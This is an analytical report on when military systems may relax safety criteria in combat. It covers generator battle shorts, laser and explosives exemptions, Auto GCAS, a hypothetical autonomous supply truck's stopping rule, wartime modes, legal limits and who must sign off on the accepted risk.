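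According to a related manual, *TM 9-6115-668-13*, soldiers can activate battle short at the generator's control cabinet or remotely, and an indicator lamp lights up when it is on. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a horn that warns of overheating in some military computers. With the shutdown bypassed, the crew has to rely on the warning and decide how long to keep the equipment running. NASA also used battle shorts on its Apollo tracking computers, but only for very short periods during critical manoeuvres, such as Apollo 8's entry into lunar orbit.

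A manual for repairing battle damage, *TM 9-6115-624-BD*, explains what to do if the switch breaks. A soldier disconnects its two wires and tapes the connectors together side by side, which takes about 15 minutes. The soldier must then watch the generator carefully, record the repair, and fix it properly as soon as practicable after the mission. The record matters because the switch can no longer restore the generator's protection, and the next crew might not know that the protection is gone.

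### Lasers that civilian rules would not allow

Soldiers use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and the beams can injure people's eyes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates lasers for all uses. Its product standard requires safety features that may include warning lights, warning labels and interlocks on the housing. But a light or bright label can reveal a soldier's position, and in its guidance, the FDA (2002) calls them inappropriate where troops need camouflage and concealment.

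The Department of Defense asked for an exemption in July 1976, a month before the standard took effect. The FDA exempted lasers that only the department uses and that are designed for combat or combat training. It also exempted lasers classified for national security. The FDA's notice to manufacturers, *Certain Military Lasers Exempt From 21 CFR 1040.10 & .11* (1976), excludes medical lasers and those intended mainly for classrooms, industry or science, so a surgical laser in a field hospital is not exempt, even near the front.

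The exemption requires the department to keep the civilian safety features as far as practicable, add controls of its own and label each exempt laser. A manufacturer needs a written exemption letter before selling a product, and a new letter after modifying it. The letter may limit the number of units, the period or the armed service that can buy them. The department can't pass an exempt laser on to anyone else until the laser meets the civilian standard. Even so, the FDA warned that several manufacturers were selling "military exempt" lasers, many of which had no written exemption.

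Today, a laser safety review authority in each military department approves use of the exemption. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Laser Protection Program for Military Lasers* (2023), the authority may waive only the civilian requirements that would interfere with the mission. Common examples are muted labels and the removal of the start-up delay from powerful lasers for covert use. The delay gives people time to get out of the way, but it also holds up a soldier who needs the beam at once. The laser must instead meet a military design standard, MIL-STD-1425A, or an approved alternative. If it can meet neither, the authority manages the risk under MIL-STD-882E.

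The second relaxation concerns how people use the laser. Normally, units must establish control procedures wherever the risk of overexposure is above a threshold set by the authority. On a range, these can include barriers that keep the beam away from people who aren't taking part. The Department of Defense drops this requirement in combat areas. Instead, it trains laser operators, and others known to be at risk of overexposure, to recognise the hazard and protect themselves. This training doesn't protect civilians who happen to look towards the beam.

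The normal exposure controls apply again when a unit takes its laser back to a range, but a laser built without a start-up delay lacks one in training as well as in combat.

### Storing explosives closer together

Armed forces keep ammunition away from people and from other ammunition. The required distance depends on the quantity of explosive:

D = K × W^(1/3)

where D is the distance in metres, W the weight of explosive in kilograms, and K a factor that depends on what the distance has to protect. Between two stores of ammunition, the default K is 2.38, so stores of 4,000 kilograms each must be about 38 metres apart. Because of the cube root, halving the distance would mean cutting each store to an eighth of its size, which is a poor bargain for a small base that needs the ammunition.

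Engineers can save space with barricades of large earth-filled containers. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) allows stores of up to 4,000 kilograms to stand only 8.5 metres apart if an approved barricade separates them. The formula alone would allow only 46 kilograms at that distance. The earth must contain no stones heavier than 4.5 kilograms, the munitions must stay at least 3.1 metres from the barricade, and someone must inspect the barricade periodically.

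The 38 metres were meant to stop an explosion in one store from promptly setting off the next. The barricade also prevents this, so the army can shorten the distance between stores without increasing the risk of a chain of explosions. People nearby still need their usual distance from blast and flying fragments.

If no barricade is adequate, the Department of Defense allows officials to accept more risk for "strategic or compelling operational requirements". They can grant a temporary waiver, generally for up to five years, or a long-term exemption. The department's components must review waivers at least every two years, and exemptions must be reviewed at least every five. The official who grants a waiver must have responsibilities that match the level of risk and control the money and other resources needed to correct the problem. The paperwork must include the number of people exposed,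 from both inside and outside the department, and the expected completion date for the correction. Five years is a long time for a temporary measure, and many operations are shorter than that.

Ammunition safety rules become less strict closer to the enemy. Permanent bases follow the ordinary standards. At temporary bases that support combat, the regional commander decides which risk-management procedures are appropriate. When troops are manoeuvring against the enemy, their own commander manages the risk to suit the mission.

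British forces can also reduce the distances on operations, but UK government rules warn that this may considerably increase the risk. Command staff in the theatre must receive a full briefing on the possible consequences and document that they accept them. If they use a foreign base, they must also consult the host nation and any other forces affected. The safety rules that troops practise in training "cannot be automatically dispensed with for operations".

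Distance is a crude measure of risk. A commander who stores ammunition at half the required distance from a barracks knows that the soldiers there are in more danger, but not how much more. The American regulation allows but doesn't require a quantitative risk assessment when officials depart from the standard distances. Commanders also tend to want shorter distances in war, when longer ones would be most useful because the risk of enemy shelling makes explosions more likely.

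### A safety function that stays on

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force lost F-16s this way in 34 mishaps that killed 24 people, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of run-time assurance for a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

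Its designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last among its requirements, and the first is that it must never make flying more dangerous. The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the software gives the example of a sensor that reports which way up the aircraft is. If the system can't verify the reading, it turns itself off, because an attempted rescue based on a wrong reading could steer the aircraft into the ground.

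The second requirement is to prevent nuisances, which are interventions or warnings that the pilot doesn't need. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the system's development, gives this a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them would ruin attacks and might get them shot down. They would also have good reason to switch it off. Suppose one version could prevent 98 of 100 crashes, but pilots found it so irritating that they disabled it on half their low-level flights. If the risk were the same on all those flights, it would prevent only 49. A version that could prevent only 90 but was always left on would save far more aircraft.

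The designers avoid nuisances by making the system wait until almost the last moment. The height an aircraft needs to recover from a dive is roughly

h = vt sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where v is the speed, t the delay before the pull-up begins, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the strength of the pull-up in g. Suppose that a fighter dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and that the system takes one second to roll it upright before pulling up at 5 g. The aircraft loses 100 metres during the delay and about 137 metres in the pull-up. With a margin of 30 metres, the system can wait until the aircraft is about 270 metres above the ground.

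A warning to the pilot would have to come before the automatic system acts. If the pilot needed three more seconds to understand the warning and respond, it would have to sound at about 570 metres. A pilot who planned to pull out at 400 metres would then get a false alarm on every attack, but would never trigger the automatic system. The automatic system can also save a pilot who has passed out.

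A late trigger leaves little room for error, so it depends on good predictions of how the aircraft will respond. In 1998, an American and Swedish team flew 29 test flights with more than 350 manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and mountainsides. One aim was to find out where the system might hinder normal tactical flying.

The Air Force began to field Auto GCAS on its F-16s in late 2014. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) reported four confirmed saves by September 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal crashes. The laboratory helped to develop the system, so it isn't a neutral source. Counting a save also requires some judgement about what would have happened otherwise, though this is easy when the pilot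 was unconscious. The four saves in about two years are consistent with the earlier record of 2.6 crashes a year, although the number of flights may have changed.

The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. The F-35 programme office forecasts that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of that fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The U.S. Air Force was still maintaining the system in March 2026, as it showed in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*. These accounts don't include a count of false interventions, which would test the second requirement directly.

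### Testing the pattern

A defensible relaxation might be one that engineers design in advance, that users can reverse, that applies only in stated conditions, and that adds risk only for people who have accepted it. The older cases meet these criteria to varying degrees.

| Relaxation | Designed in advance? | Reversible? | Stated conditions? | Only people who accepted the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
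| Battle short | Yes | Yes, with a switch | Battle, though the crew judges when | Mostly, if the crew counts as accepting it |
| Missing laser safety features | Yes | Only by modifying the laser | Combat, combat training or classified lasers | No |
| Fewer laser exposure controls | Yes, with training instead | Yes, on leaving the combat area | Combat areas | No |
| Explosives waiver | Often not | Yes, by moving the ammunition or people | Compelling need, with a time limit | Not necessarily |

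The barricade doesn't belong in the table because it replaces one protection with another. Auto GCAS doesn't either, since nobody relaxes it for combat. Its designers removed most of the reason to switch it off by making it interfere very little.

The last condition is the weakest, because even a generator crew seldom accepts a risk the way a patient consents to an operation. A commander accepts it for them, and they follow orders, as is normal in military service. The crew at least knows about the danger and benefits if the radar stays on. A family living near an ammunition depot may neither know about the danger nor benefit from the risk. The duty to consult a host nation helps by giving the family's government a say, but that is not the same as the family's own agreement.

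Long use by armed forces is also only weak evidence that these relaxations do more good than harm. To judge battle short, one would need to know how often it kept a vital machine running, how often it destroyed one and how many people it hurt. Manuals cover what soldiers may do and what precautions they should take, but not these results. The evidence for Auto GCAS is stronger because someone counted the crashes it prevented.

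### Where the comparison with autonomy breaks down

The effects of a battle short are fairly predictable. Engineers can run a generator with low oil pressure on a test stand and measure how long it lasts. They can calculate how far a laser beam stays dangerous and how far a blast reaches. In each case, the equipment works much as it did before the limit changed, but with less protection.

An army that turned off the truck's stopping rule would know far less about the result, because the danger would depend on who was on the road, how they moved and what the software did next. The software's behavior would be especially uncertain if it had come to rely on its monitor during training. An ambusher could also create the danger deliberately by sending a person into the road, whereas no enemy can move a mountain into an F-16's path.

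The older cases also rely on someone to notice trouble. A horn warns the crew that a computer is overheating, and a soldier watches the generator with the taped wires. If Auto GCAS turns itself off because of a doubtful sensor reading, a pilot can normally still fly the aircraft. If the truck's monitor turned itself off because its camera was muddy, there would be no driver to take over, and perhaps no radio link to a remote operator. If the vision component failed to recognise a man in a dark coat, no warning would sound, because the software would not have detected him or the error.

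The truck could still have an ordinary battle short for its engine. If the engine overheated in an ambush, the truck could override the temperature limit and keep driving, and the army would probably lose an engine at worst. But engineers would have to assess each fault separately, as they did for the radar's generator, because overriding a warning about overheated brakes might leave the truck unable to stop for someone in the road.

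## Deciding which criteria carry over to battlefield use

Other safety limits need the same individual judgement as the truck's temperature limits. Seven questions settle most cases:

1. Whom does the criterion protect?
2. Does it prevent a mishap or restrain the intended effect?
3. Does the hazard persist in combat?
4. What does compliance cost the mission?
5. Can an enemy exploit it?
6. Does the law require it in war?
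7. Does the evidence for the system still hold once the limit is gone?

No standard contains this list of seven questions. Braun and colleagues distinguish mishaps from intended effects, and British safety rules count lost capability as a drawback. American policy is a basis for the questions about persistent hazards, the law and the evidence. The questions about whom a criterion protects and what an enemy can exploit are this report's own synthesis from cases such as the truck, as is the idea of asking all seven together.

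### What each question decides

The military can usually drop a criterion if the people it protects won't be present in combat. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, describe a hypothetical warship whose crew would leave before an extremely dangerous operation. The ship would then run itself, switch off life support and perhaps remove the oxygen from some compartments to reduce the risk of fire. A rule requiring breathable air in every compartment would protect nobody on the empty ship. But dropping the rule could kill anyone still aboard, so the navy would need a reliable way to confirm that everyone had left.

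An army can also drop safety limits that only restrain the intended effect. A test range might require a missile to carry a dummy warhead, but that would defeat the missile's purpose in battle. A device that keeps a live warhead from exploding in its launcher prevents a mishap without making the missile less destructive to its target. Harm from interception debris is harder to classify. It is unintentional, but a commander who orders the launch knows the debris will fall, and so has to judge whether the harm is lawful.

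Whether a hazard persists depends on what the system is doing. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk in the current mode and environment. A drone with armed weapons is unsafe in storage but safe, "except to the enemy", when it engages a target. Some hazards get worse in combat. For example, a weapon that might fire by accident is more dangerous when tired soldiers have to load it in the dark.

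Compliance can also have greater drawbacks in battle. Monkhouse, in *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, contrasts civilian driving, which emphasizes taking enough time to decide safely, with military driving, where a vehicle may have to respond to a threat in a split second. The army should still assess the drawbacks of each criterion separately, since some have almost none. If soldiers must lock the truck's wheels before unloading it, and this takes two seconds, there is little reason to drop the rule anywhere.

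American policy on autonomous weapons takes such drawbacks into account. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires developers to minimise failures. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

An enemy, unlike fog or ice, can adapt to a safety rule. Under the directive, a weapon has failed if jamming, false signals or decoys stop it from working as intended. It seems reasonable to treat a safety limit that an enemy can trigger on purpose the same way. That is a reason to change the limit, but not necessarily to remove it. For example, if a jammer can force a drone to land, a second radio link might solve the problem without weakening the landing rule.

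Removing a limit also changes the system that testers evaluated. The Department of Defense's guide gives the example of engineers who remove a drone's remote-control function and, with it, the checks on all communications with the drone. The directive requires testers to characterise an autonomous weapon's behaviour in each new or revised operating state that results from changes after its initial operational test.

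The seven answers aren't equally important. If the law requires a criterion in war, the army has to keep it whatever the consequences. If nobody knows how the system behaves without a limit, the army should wait for evidence before dropping it, even if all the other answers support doing so. Officials have to weigh the remaining answers against each other.

### Eight common criteria

The verdicts below are judgements about typical cases, and the details of a particular system could justify a different one.

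| Criterion | Answers that decide the case | Verdict for combat |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft | Protects crews and aircraft, but wide spacing may weaken a formation | Adjusted: smaller between uncrewed aircraft, unchanged around crewed ones |
| Geofence around the range | Protects people outside the range, which the system has left | Replaced by limits on the mission's area and duration |
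| Behaviour on lost link | The hazard persists, but an enemy can trigger the response by jamming | Adjusted: a preset response suited to each mission |
| Stopping for people | Protects bystanders and soldiers, but an enemy can exploit it | Adjusted: the truck must still avoid people, but may reverse or drive around them |
| Lights and civilian transponders | Reveal the system's position | Dropped near the enemy, with other protection for civilian traffic |
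| Arming interlocks | The hazard persists, and compliance costs little | Kept |
| Operator shutdown | The hazard persists, but the link may fail or an enemy may seize it | Kept where a link is feasible, otherwise replaced by a time limit |
| Target-identification error | A mistake that is harmless in a test can kill in combat | Adjusted, usually to a stricter limit |

Arming interlocks are the easiest to keep. The Department of Defense recommends that a weapon on an uncrewed system fire only after it receives at least two separate messages in the right order, each from a separate action. AI must not be able to bypass these safeguards. The delay from the extra step could matter when a defensive weapon has only seconds to intercept a missile, but an operator can arm the weapon as soon as a threat seems likely, leaving only the firing step. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*,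 notes that the American military has had such defensive systems for decades and concludes from their record that they need safeguards against firing too early and against killing civilians or friendly troops.

The distance between aircraft is harder to judge because flying closer together raises the risk of collision but can also protect the aircraft from the enemy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 uncrewed aircraft fly far apart and the enemy shoots down four. If they fly close together, they jam the enemy's radar more effectively and the enemy shoots down only one, but a collision destroys two more. The closer formation loses three aircraft instead of four, so the army might reasonably reduce the distance. If a crewed jet joins the formation, the army also has to consider the risk to its crew. The Department recommends putting people's safety first when uncrewed systems operate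 alongside crewed ones, even if that means losing an uncrewed system.

Turning off a civilian transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, moves some risk to airline passengers. The army can limit this risk by closing the airspace or agreeing on separate routes and altitudes. A drone can also receive other aircraft's transponder signals and steer clear of those aircraft without transmitting anything itself, which would keep some of the protection the broadcast provided.

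On a test range, it may be sensible to end a drone's flight if it loses its radio link. In combat, the same rule would let an enemy destroy drones with a jammer. Flying home automatically is no better if the enemy can follow the drone to its launch site. The Department recommends choosing a preset response based on the mission, location and environment. Its guide describes a ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. In another example, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state and circled until it ran out of fuel.

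The response also has to distinguish a fault from planned radio silence. The Department advises that a weapon that unexpectedly loses contact should not select new targets by itself, and that any earlier operator approval should expire after a suitable time. Without an expiry time, a drone might attack a building an hour after the enemy had left and a family had moved back in.

An operator's ability to shut a system down is valuable in combat, but an enemy might try to use it too. The Department recommends an abort function "if appropriate and feasible", separate from the AI software and protected against unauthorised commands. Several people may need to be able to stop a weapon from firing on a test range, but in battle the army may want to issue fewer control units because the enemy could capture them. If the system will be out of contact, a time limit set before launch can provide some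 of the same protection.

Leaving out manual controls can be an expensive mistake. Spayne and colleagues interviewed people who described developers of autonomous ships and cars who had assumed their systems would never need manual control. Some later had to add the controls, and others abandoned their trials.

Target identification often needs a stricter limit in combat than in testing. Suppose a vision component recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. On a range with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it flags 95 tanks and one truck, so 99 per cent of the flagged vehicles are tanks. In a town with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same component flags nine or ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles. About half the flagged vehicles are now civilian, even though the component's error rates haven't changed.

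To get back to 99 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. They could do this by raising the component's threshold for identifying a vehicle as a tank, but it would then miss more tanks. They could also limit the weapon to places with few civilian vehicles, or require an operator to confirm each target. A commander can't work out which of these precautions are needed in the town from a criterion that specifies only the component's accuracy on the range.

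### What the law takes out of engineers' hands

The law of armed conflict limits the harm an army may cause civilians in pursuit of military advantage. Distinction requires an army to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires an army to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for example by checking the target, choosing a different weapon or giving a warning.

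Engineers can make these duties easier or harder to comply with, but they can't turn them into ordinary design trade-offs. Proportionality, for example, requires the commander to weigh the expected harm of each attack against its expected advantage, rather than apply a fixed ratio of civilian deaths to destroyed tanks. Both the harm and the advantage may change within minutes. A permanent setting that allowed two civilian deaths per target would be too permissive for an unimportant target, and the commander would still have to look for a less harmful way to attack an important one.

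Distinction also requires more than recognising a uniform, because the law forbids attacks on enemy soldiers who are wounded, out of action or surrendering. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, ask whether a system that recognises people could tell when someone was in one of these conditions. A component could therefore identify soldiers with 99.9 per cent accuracy and still direct a weapon at someone the law protects. Conn and colleagues add that people may change their appearance and behaviour once they know about the system.

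The Department of Defense requires a legal review when it acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon, covering all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. If engineers add a combat setting that loosens the rules for selecting targets, the lawyers should review the weapon in that setting. They would learn little about the weapon soldiers will use from reviewing it in its more cautious peacetime setting.

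The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the supply truck. But Conn and colleagues warn that autonomy in military systems other than weapons can also cause unintended deaths. They recommend assessing each autonomous function separately instead of asking only whether the whole system is an autonomous weapon. Deciding whether to drive on towards a person, for example, is more controversial than planning a route.

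Driving a truck through an ambush isn't normally an attack in the legal sense, so the rule on proportionality in attacks may not apply directly. But under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an army must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The protocol binds Britain. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. An enemy who forces a farmer into the road breaks the law, but the farmer is still protected.

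### Limits on time and area

The directive sets one requirement for autonomous weapons that closely resembles a test boundary. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The commander's intentions may also include other limits, such as environmental conditions.

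The time limit matters because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a commander watches a road junction, sees only enemy vehicles and launches a weapon that will search the area for targets. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that none will arrive is 88 per cent over 15 minutes and 37 per cent over two hours. The size of the search area matters for the same reason. Doubling the search radius quadruples the area, and if traffic is evenly spread, the chance of 15 minutes without a civilian vehicle falls from 88 to 61 per cent.

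This boundary gives less protection than one around a test range, because testers can clear a range before they start, whereas civilians may live inside the area a commander chooses. The weapon must therefore still distinguish between people and objects within it. The directive also sets no maximum hours or kilometres, so a careless commander could choose limits too wide to protect anyone. An enemy may try to exploit narrow limits by hiding until the weapon's time runs out. The commander can then look at the area again and launch another weapon, which costs more than letting the first one search for longer but uses fresher information.

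The Department's safety guide recommends similar limits for uncrewed systems in general. If an autonomous function could cause a mishap, the guide says designers should consider limiting how long it runs, where it runs and how much it can influence the system's movements. An army could let the truck drive under combat rules only on one stretch of road and only for the next 20 minutes.

The wording of the directive may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In the same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force from departmental policy into a legal requirement.

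### The truck in an ambush

Suppose attackers put someone in the road to stop the truck, and soldiers are travelling in the vehicles behind it. The figures here are invented. If the truck stops, there is a 30 per cent chance that the attackers will trap the convoy. They kill an average of one soldier for every ten convoys they trap. Keeping the rule therefore results in 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, expected soldiers' deaths per encounter.

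If the truck drives on, the convoy escapes. But in one encounter in ten, the person in the road is a bystander. The truck hits that bystander 40 per cent of the time, and half of those it hits die. Dropping the rule causes 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.02, expected bystander deaths per encounter. Over 1,000 encounters, the army would lose 30 soldiers by keeping the rule and kill 20 bystanders by dropping it, so dropping it would result in fewer deaths overall.

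That result depends heavily on how often the person is a bystander. If the proportion is 15 per cent, the two options lead to the same number of deaths, and if it is 20 per cent, dropping the rule leads to more. The enemy also has some control over the proportion. Once attackers learn that the trucks no longer stop, they have a reason to keep their own fighters off the road and force villagers onto it. But a truck that always stops may invite more ambushes. If keeping the rule triples the number of ambushes, 0.09 soldiers die for every 0.02 bystanders the army would kill by dropping it.

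Even if everyone agreed on the figures, dropping the rule would move the risk from soldiers to civilians, much like the "risk subsidy" in civilian traffic. Braun and colleagues note that the people a defence system puts at risk may not be those who make decisions about it. Monkhouse expects people to accept military AI that saves lives on the battlefield even if some risk remains. Acceptance seems more likely when the system saves the same people it puts at risk.

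One reply to the calculation is that an army has duties that limit such trades. Soldiers are trained and equipped to face danger, partly so that civilians don't have to. Also, if the truck stops, the enemy kills the soldiers, but if it drives on, the army's own truck kills the bystander. Many people consider it worse to kill someone than to fail to prevent a death.

This view doesn't have to be absolute. Suppose that an army should accept up to *w* soldiers' deaths to avoid killing one bystander. Dropping the rule is then justified only if

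0.03 > 0.02w

which means that *w* must be below 1.5. Someone who thinks that the army should accept two soldiers' deaths to avoid killing one bystander would keep the rule, despite the higher total. Someone who thinks that the army must never knowingly drive at a bystander would keep it whatever the figures were.

Spayne and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a hypothetical warship fire. An AI judges that the engineers in a burning compartment can neither put the fire out nor escape before it spreads. It seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. Many people would find this horrifying, but the engineers belong to the crew, and a human officer might have made the same decision. The bystander in front of the truck, by contrast, never joined the army and gains nothing from the convoy's escape.

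Defenders of dropping the rule can appeal to military necessity. The soldiers may be conscripts who didn't choose the danger either, and troops at the front may be unable to defend a town without the ammunition. Suppose that each stopped convoy also leads to 0.02 deaths among civilians in that town. Keeping the rule would then lead to 0.03 soldier deaths and 0.02 civilian deaths, while dropping it would lead to only 0.02 civilian deaths. The law also accepts that armies will sometimes cause civilian deaths that they foresee but don't intend.

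This is a serious argument, but it has limits. The deaths in the town are much harder to estimate than the deaths on the road, and the army that wants to drive on would make the estimate. The law of armed conflict already accounts for military necessity, so an army can't invoke necessity again to set aside a rule that protects civilians. And driving at a bystander isn't necessary if there is a less harmful way to save the convoy.

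The truck might, for example, brake and then reverse out along a route that its escort has kept clear. If that causes an average of 0.01 soldiers' deaths and 0.001 bystanders' deaths per encounter, it is better than both original options. The Department of Defense also mentions giving operators enough time to regain control after civilians enter a robotic convoy. If an operator needs eight seconds, a truck driving at 40 km/h covers 89 metres before the operator can act, so it should slow well before a likely ambush site.

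These alternatives are the reason to adjust the stopping rule instead of dropping it. If none of them works, a commander on the spot is better placed than an engineer to choose between soldiers and a bystander. If the army programmed the truck to run down attackers, the harm would be intended, and the case for reviewing the truck as a weapon would be strong.

### Separate modes for peace and war

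An army could give the truck a peacetime mode with the full stopping rule and a wartime mode with the adjusted one. Modes let an army keep a strict criterion for most of a system's life and relax it only when there is a reason, as battle short does for a generator. Spayne and colleagues' interviewees agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, like the volume of a radio. The hypothetical warship's crew could choose among five states, from routine cruising to combat with nobody on board.

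The most obvious danger is that a truck will be in the wrong mode. Suppose an army has 100 trucks, changes the mode of each one twice a day for 300 days a year, and makes a mistake once in 10,000 changes. That is 60,000 changes and about six mistakes a year. If a truck is still in wartime mode when it returns to a public road, it may not stop for a child. If it is in peacetime mode during an ambush, it may trap the convoy.

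The Department of Defense recommends that uncrewed systems start up in a known safe state, confirm that they are in a safe state before changing modes, and reject commands that aren't valid in the current mode. A system may skip the confirmation if the new mode would be safer in the circumstances. These rules don't determine which mode is safe. If the truck's computer restarts during an ambush, returning to peacetime mode protects bystanders but may endanger the soldiers behind it. Engineers have to choose the default in advance, and peacetime mode seems better because a truck that has just restarted may have little information about its surroundings.

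A wartime mode can also be the least tested part of the system. Soldiers will use peacetime mode on nearly every journey, so even years of use may produce almost no evidence about wartime mode. The directive requires tests of new operating states only for weapons, but the same reasoning applies to the truck. The army would need to test the wartime mode with dummies and virtual people, and to test switching between modes while the truck is moving. Soldiers would also have to train in wartime mode, so that combat isn't the first time they see how the truck behaves without its usual limits.

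Testing grows quickly if each limit has its own switch. Four switches produce 16 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. The Department expects programmes to assess the safety-related functions of an uncrewed system for every combination of its capabilities. An army can reduce this work by offering only two or three fixed modes, but then a driver's unit that wanted only to turn off the headlights might also have to accept the looser stopping rule.

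Areas where troops and civilians mix are a problem however many modes a truck has. An 80-kilometre supply route may pass through several villages where people are still farming and going to school, with fighting only in the last few kilometres. Using a single wartime mode for the whole journey would expose those villagers to a risk unrelated to the fighting. The truck could change modes at set points on a map, but a false satellite signal could then make it change in the wrong place. The army could instead require a commander to authorise wartime mode for a short period, after which the truck would return to the stricter rule unless the commander renewed the authorisation.

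The villagers also have to guess which mode the truck is in. If they have seen army trucks stop for people every day for a year, they may step into the road without hesitating. A warning light would show them that the rules had changed, but ambushers would see it too.

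## Who may relax a criterion, and on what evidence

Somebody has to approve a supply truck with a wartime mode before a commander can switch it to that mode. Suppose the peacetime criterion requires the truck to stop within 18 metres from 40 km/h, but the truck needs 30 metres on the wet clay near the front. An exemption would put all military trucks outside the criterion. A waiver would keep the criterion in force but let these trucks miss it, perhaps for six months. Officials could also tailor the criterion by rewriting it for this programme, for example to allow 30 metres on clay. Under risk acceptance, the criterion stays as it is and a named authority decides to proceed, knowing that the truck might kill someone who steps out 25 metres ahead.

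The choice affects what people can find out later. A waiver leaves a record that the truck missed its criterion. After tailoring, the truck meets the revised criterion, and the unit that receives it may never learn that the limit used to be 18 metres. An exemption may leave no record about this truck, because nobody had to ask for permission. Whichever route the army takes, somebody still has to accept the risk, because allowing a longer stopping distance doesn't settle whether it is safe enough for the people on that road.

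Armed forces and governments use all four. The European Union exempts military AI from its AI Act. Under *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), the Department of the Air Force's safety rule for the Arnold test complex, staff send waiver requests up the chain of command. The requirement's tier determines which authority decides the request. The US Army recently let programmes tailor the requirements they must meet before soldiers receive new equipment. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official must formally accept a known risk before a programme exposes anyone to it.

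### Exemptions without a replacement

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, it doesn't cover a system that an army uses only to search recorded video for the faces of enemy agents. If a police force used AI for this kind of search, the Act would class the system as high-risk and require risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and adequate accuracy, among other things. The Act would also apply if the army later lent its system to the police.

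In the preamble to the EU AI Act, lawmakers call public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. That law protects civilians from attack, but it contains no accuracy threshold for face recognition and no rules on training data. An army may have its own rules on both, possibly stricter than the Act's, but the Act's military exemption doesn't require it to have any.

Military aircraft have had a separate status for much longer. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, covers only civil aircraft. It treats aircraft in military, customs and police service as state aircraft, so its airworthiness standards don't apply to the army's cargo drone. Governments still need permission to fly state aircraft over another country, and when they write rules for these aircraft, they must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil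 aircraft". That phrase doesn't specify how far the drone must stay from an airliner, so military authorities have to set the distance themselves.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. In 2010, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the ministry but independent of the units that fly.

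British defence policy also has a general rule meant to prevent such gaps. Where a health and safety law exempts defence, the ministry commits to arrangements at least as good as the law's, as far as reasonably practicable. The American exemption for military lasers has a similar condition. The EU could have attached one to its exemption without subjecting armies to the whole Act.

### Who signs for the risk

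In American programmes, the higher a risk's grade in the MIL-STD-882E matrix, the more senior the official who accepts it. A briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, describes an older policy in which the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official in a military department, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts Serious risks, and programme managers generally accept the rest.

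The grade therefore determines how senior an official must accept the risk. If analysts count the truck's deaths per kilometre, its risk is Medium and a programme manager could accept it. If they count deaths per year, the risk is High and the department's top procurement official must accept it. This is a good reason to set the unit of exposure before anyone calculates the grade.

According to the NDIA briefing, the user representative who must agree to a High or Serious risk should be about as senior as the accepting official, who may refuse the risk even if the representative agrees. For example, a transport regiment might agree because the trucks would keep its drivers out of ambushes. The acquisition executive could still refuse because of the danger to villagers, and should probably consider that danger with particular care because the regiment, unlike the villagers, benefits from the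 trucks.

An acceptance can also go out of date. AcqNotes, a reference website on defence procurement, reproduces the standard's requirement that the government keep the configuration and documents behind each decision for the life of the system. If mishap reports or user feedback later show that a hazard is worse than thought, the programme needs an official to accept the revised risk. For example, if the truck hits two people in its first month, the programme can't keep relying on the original signature.

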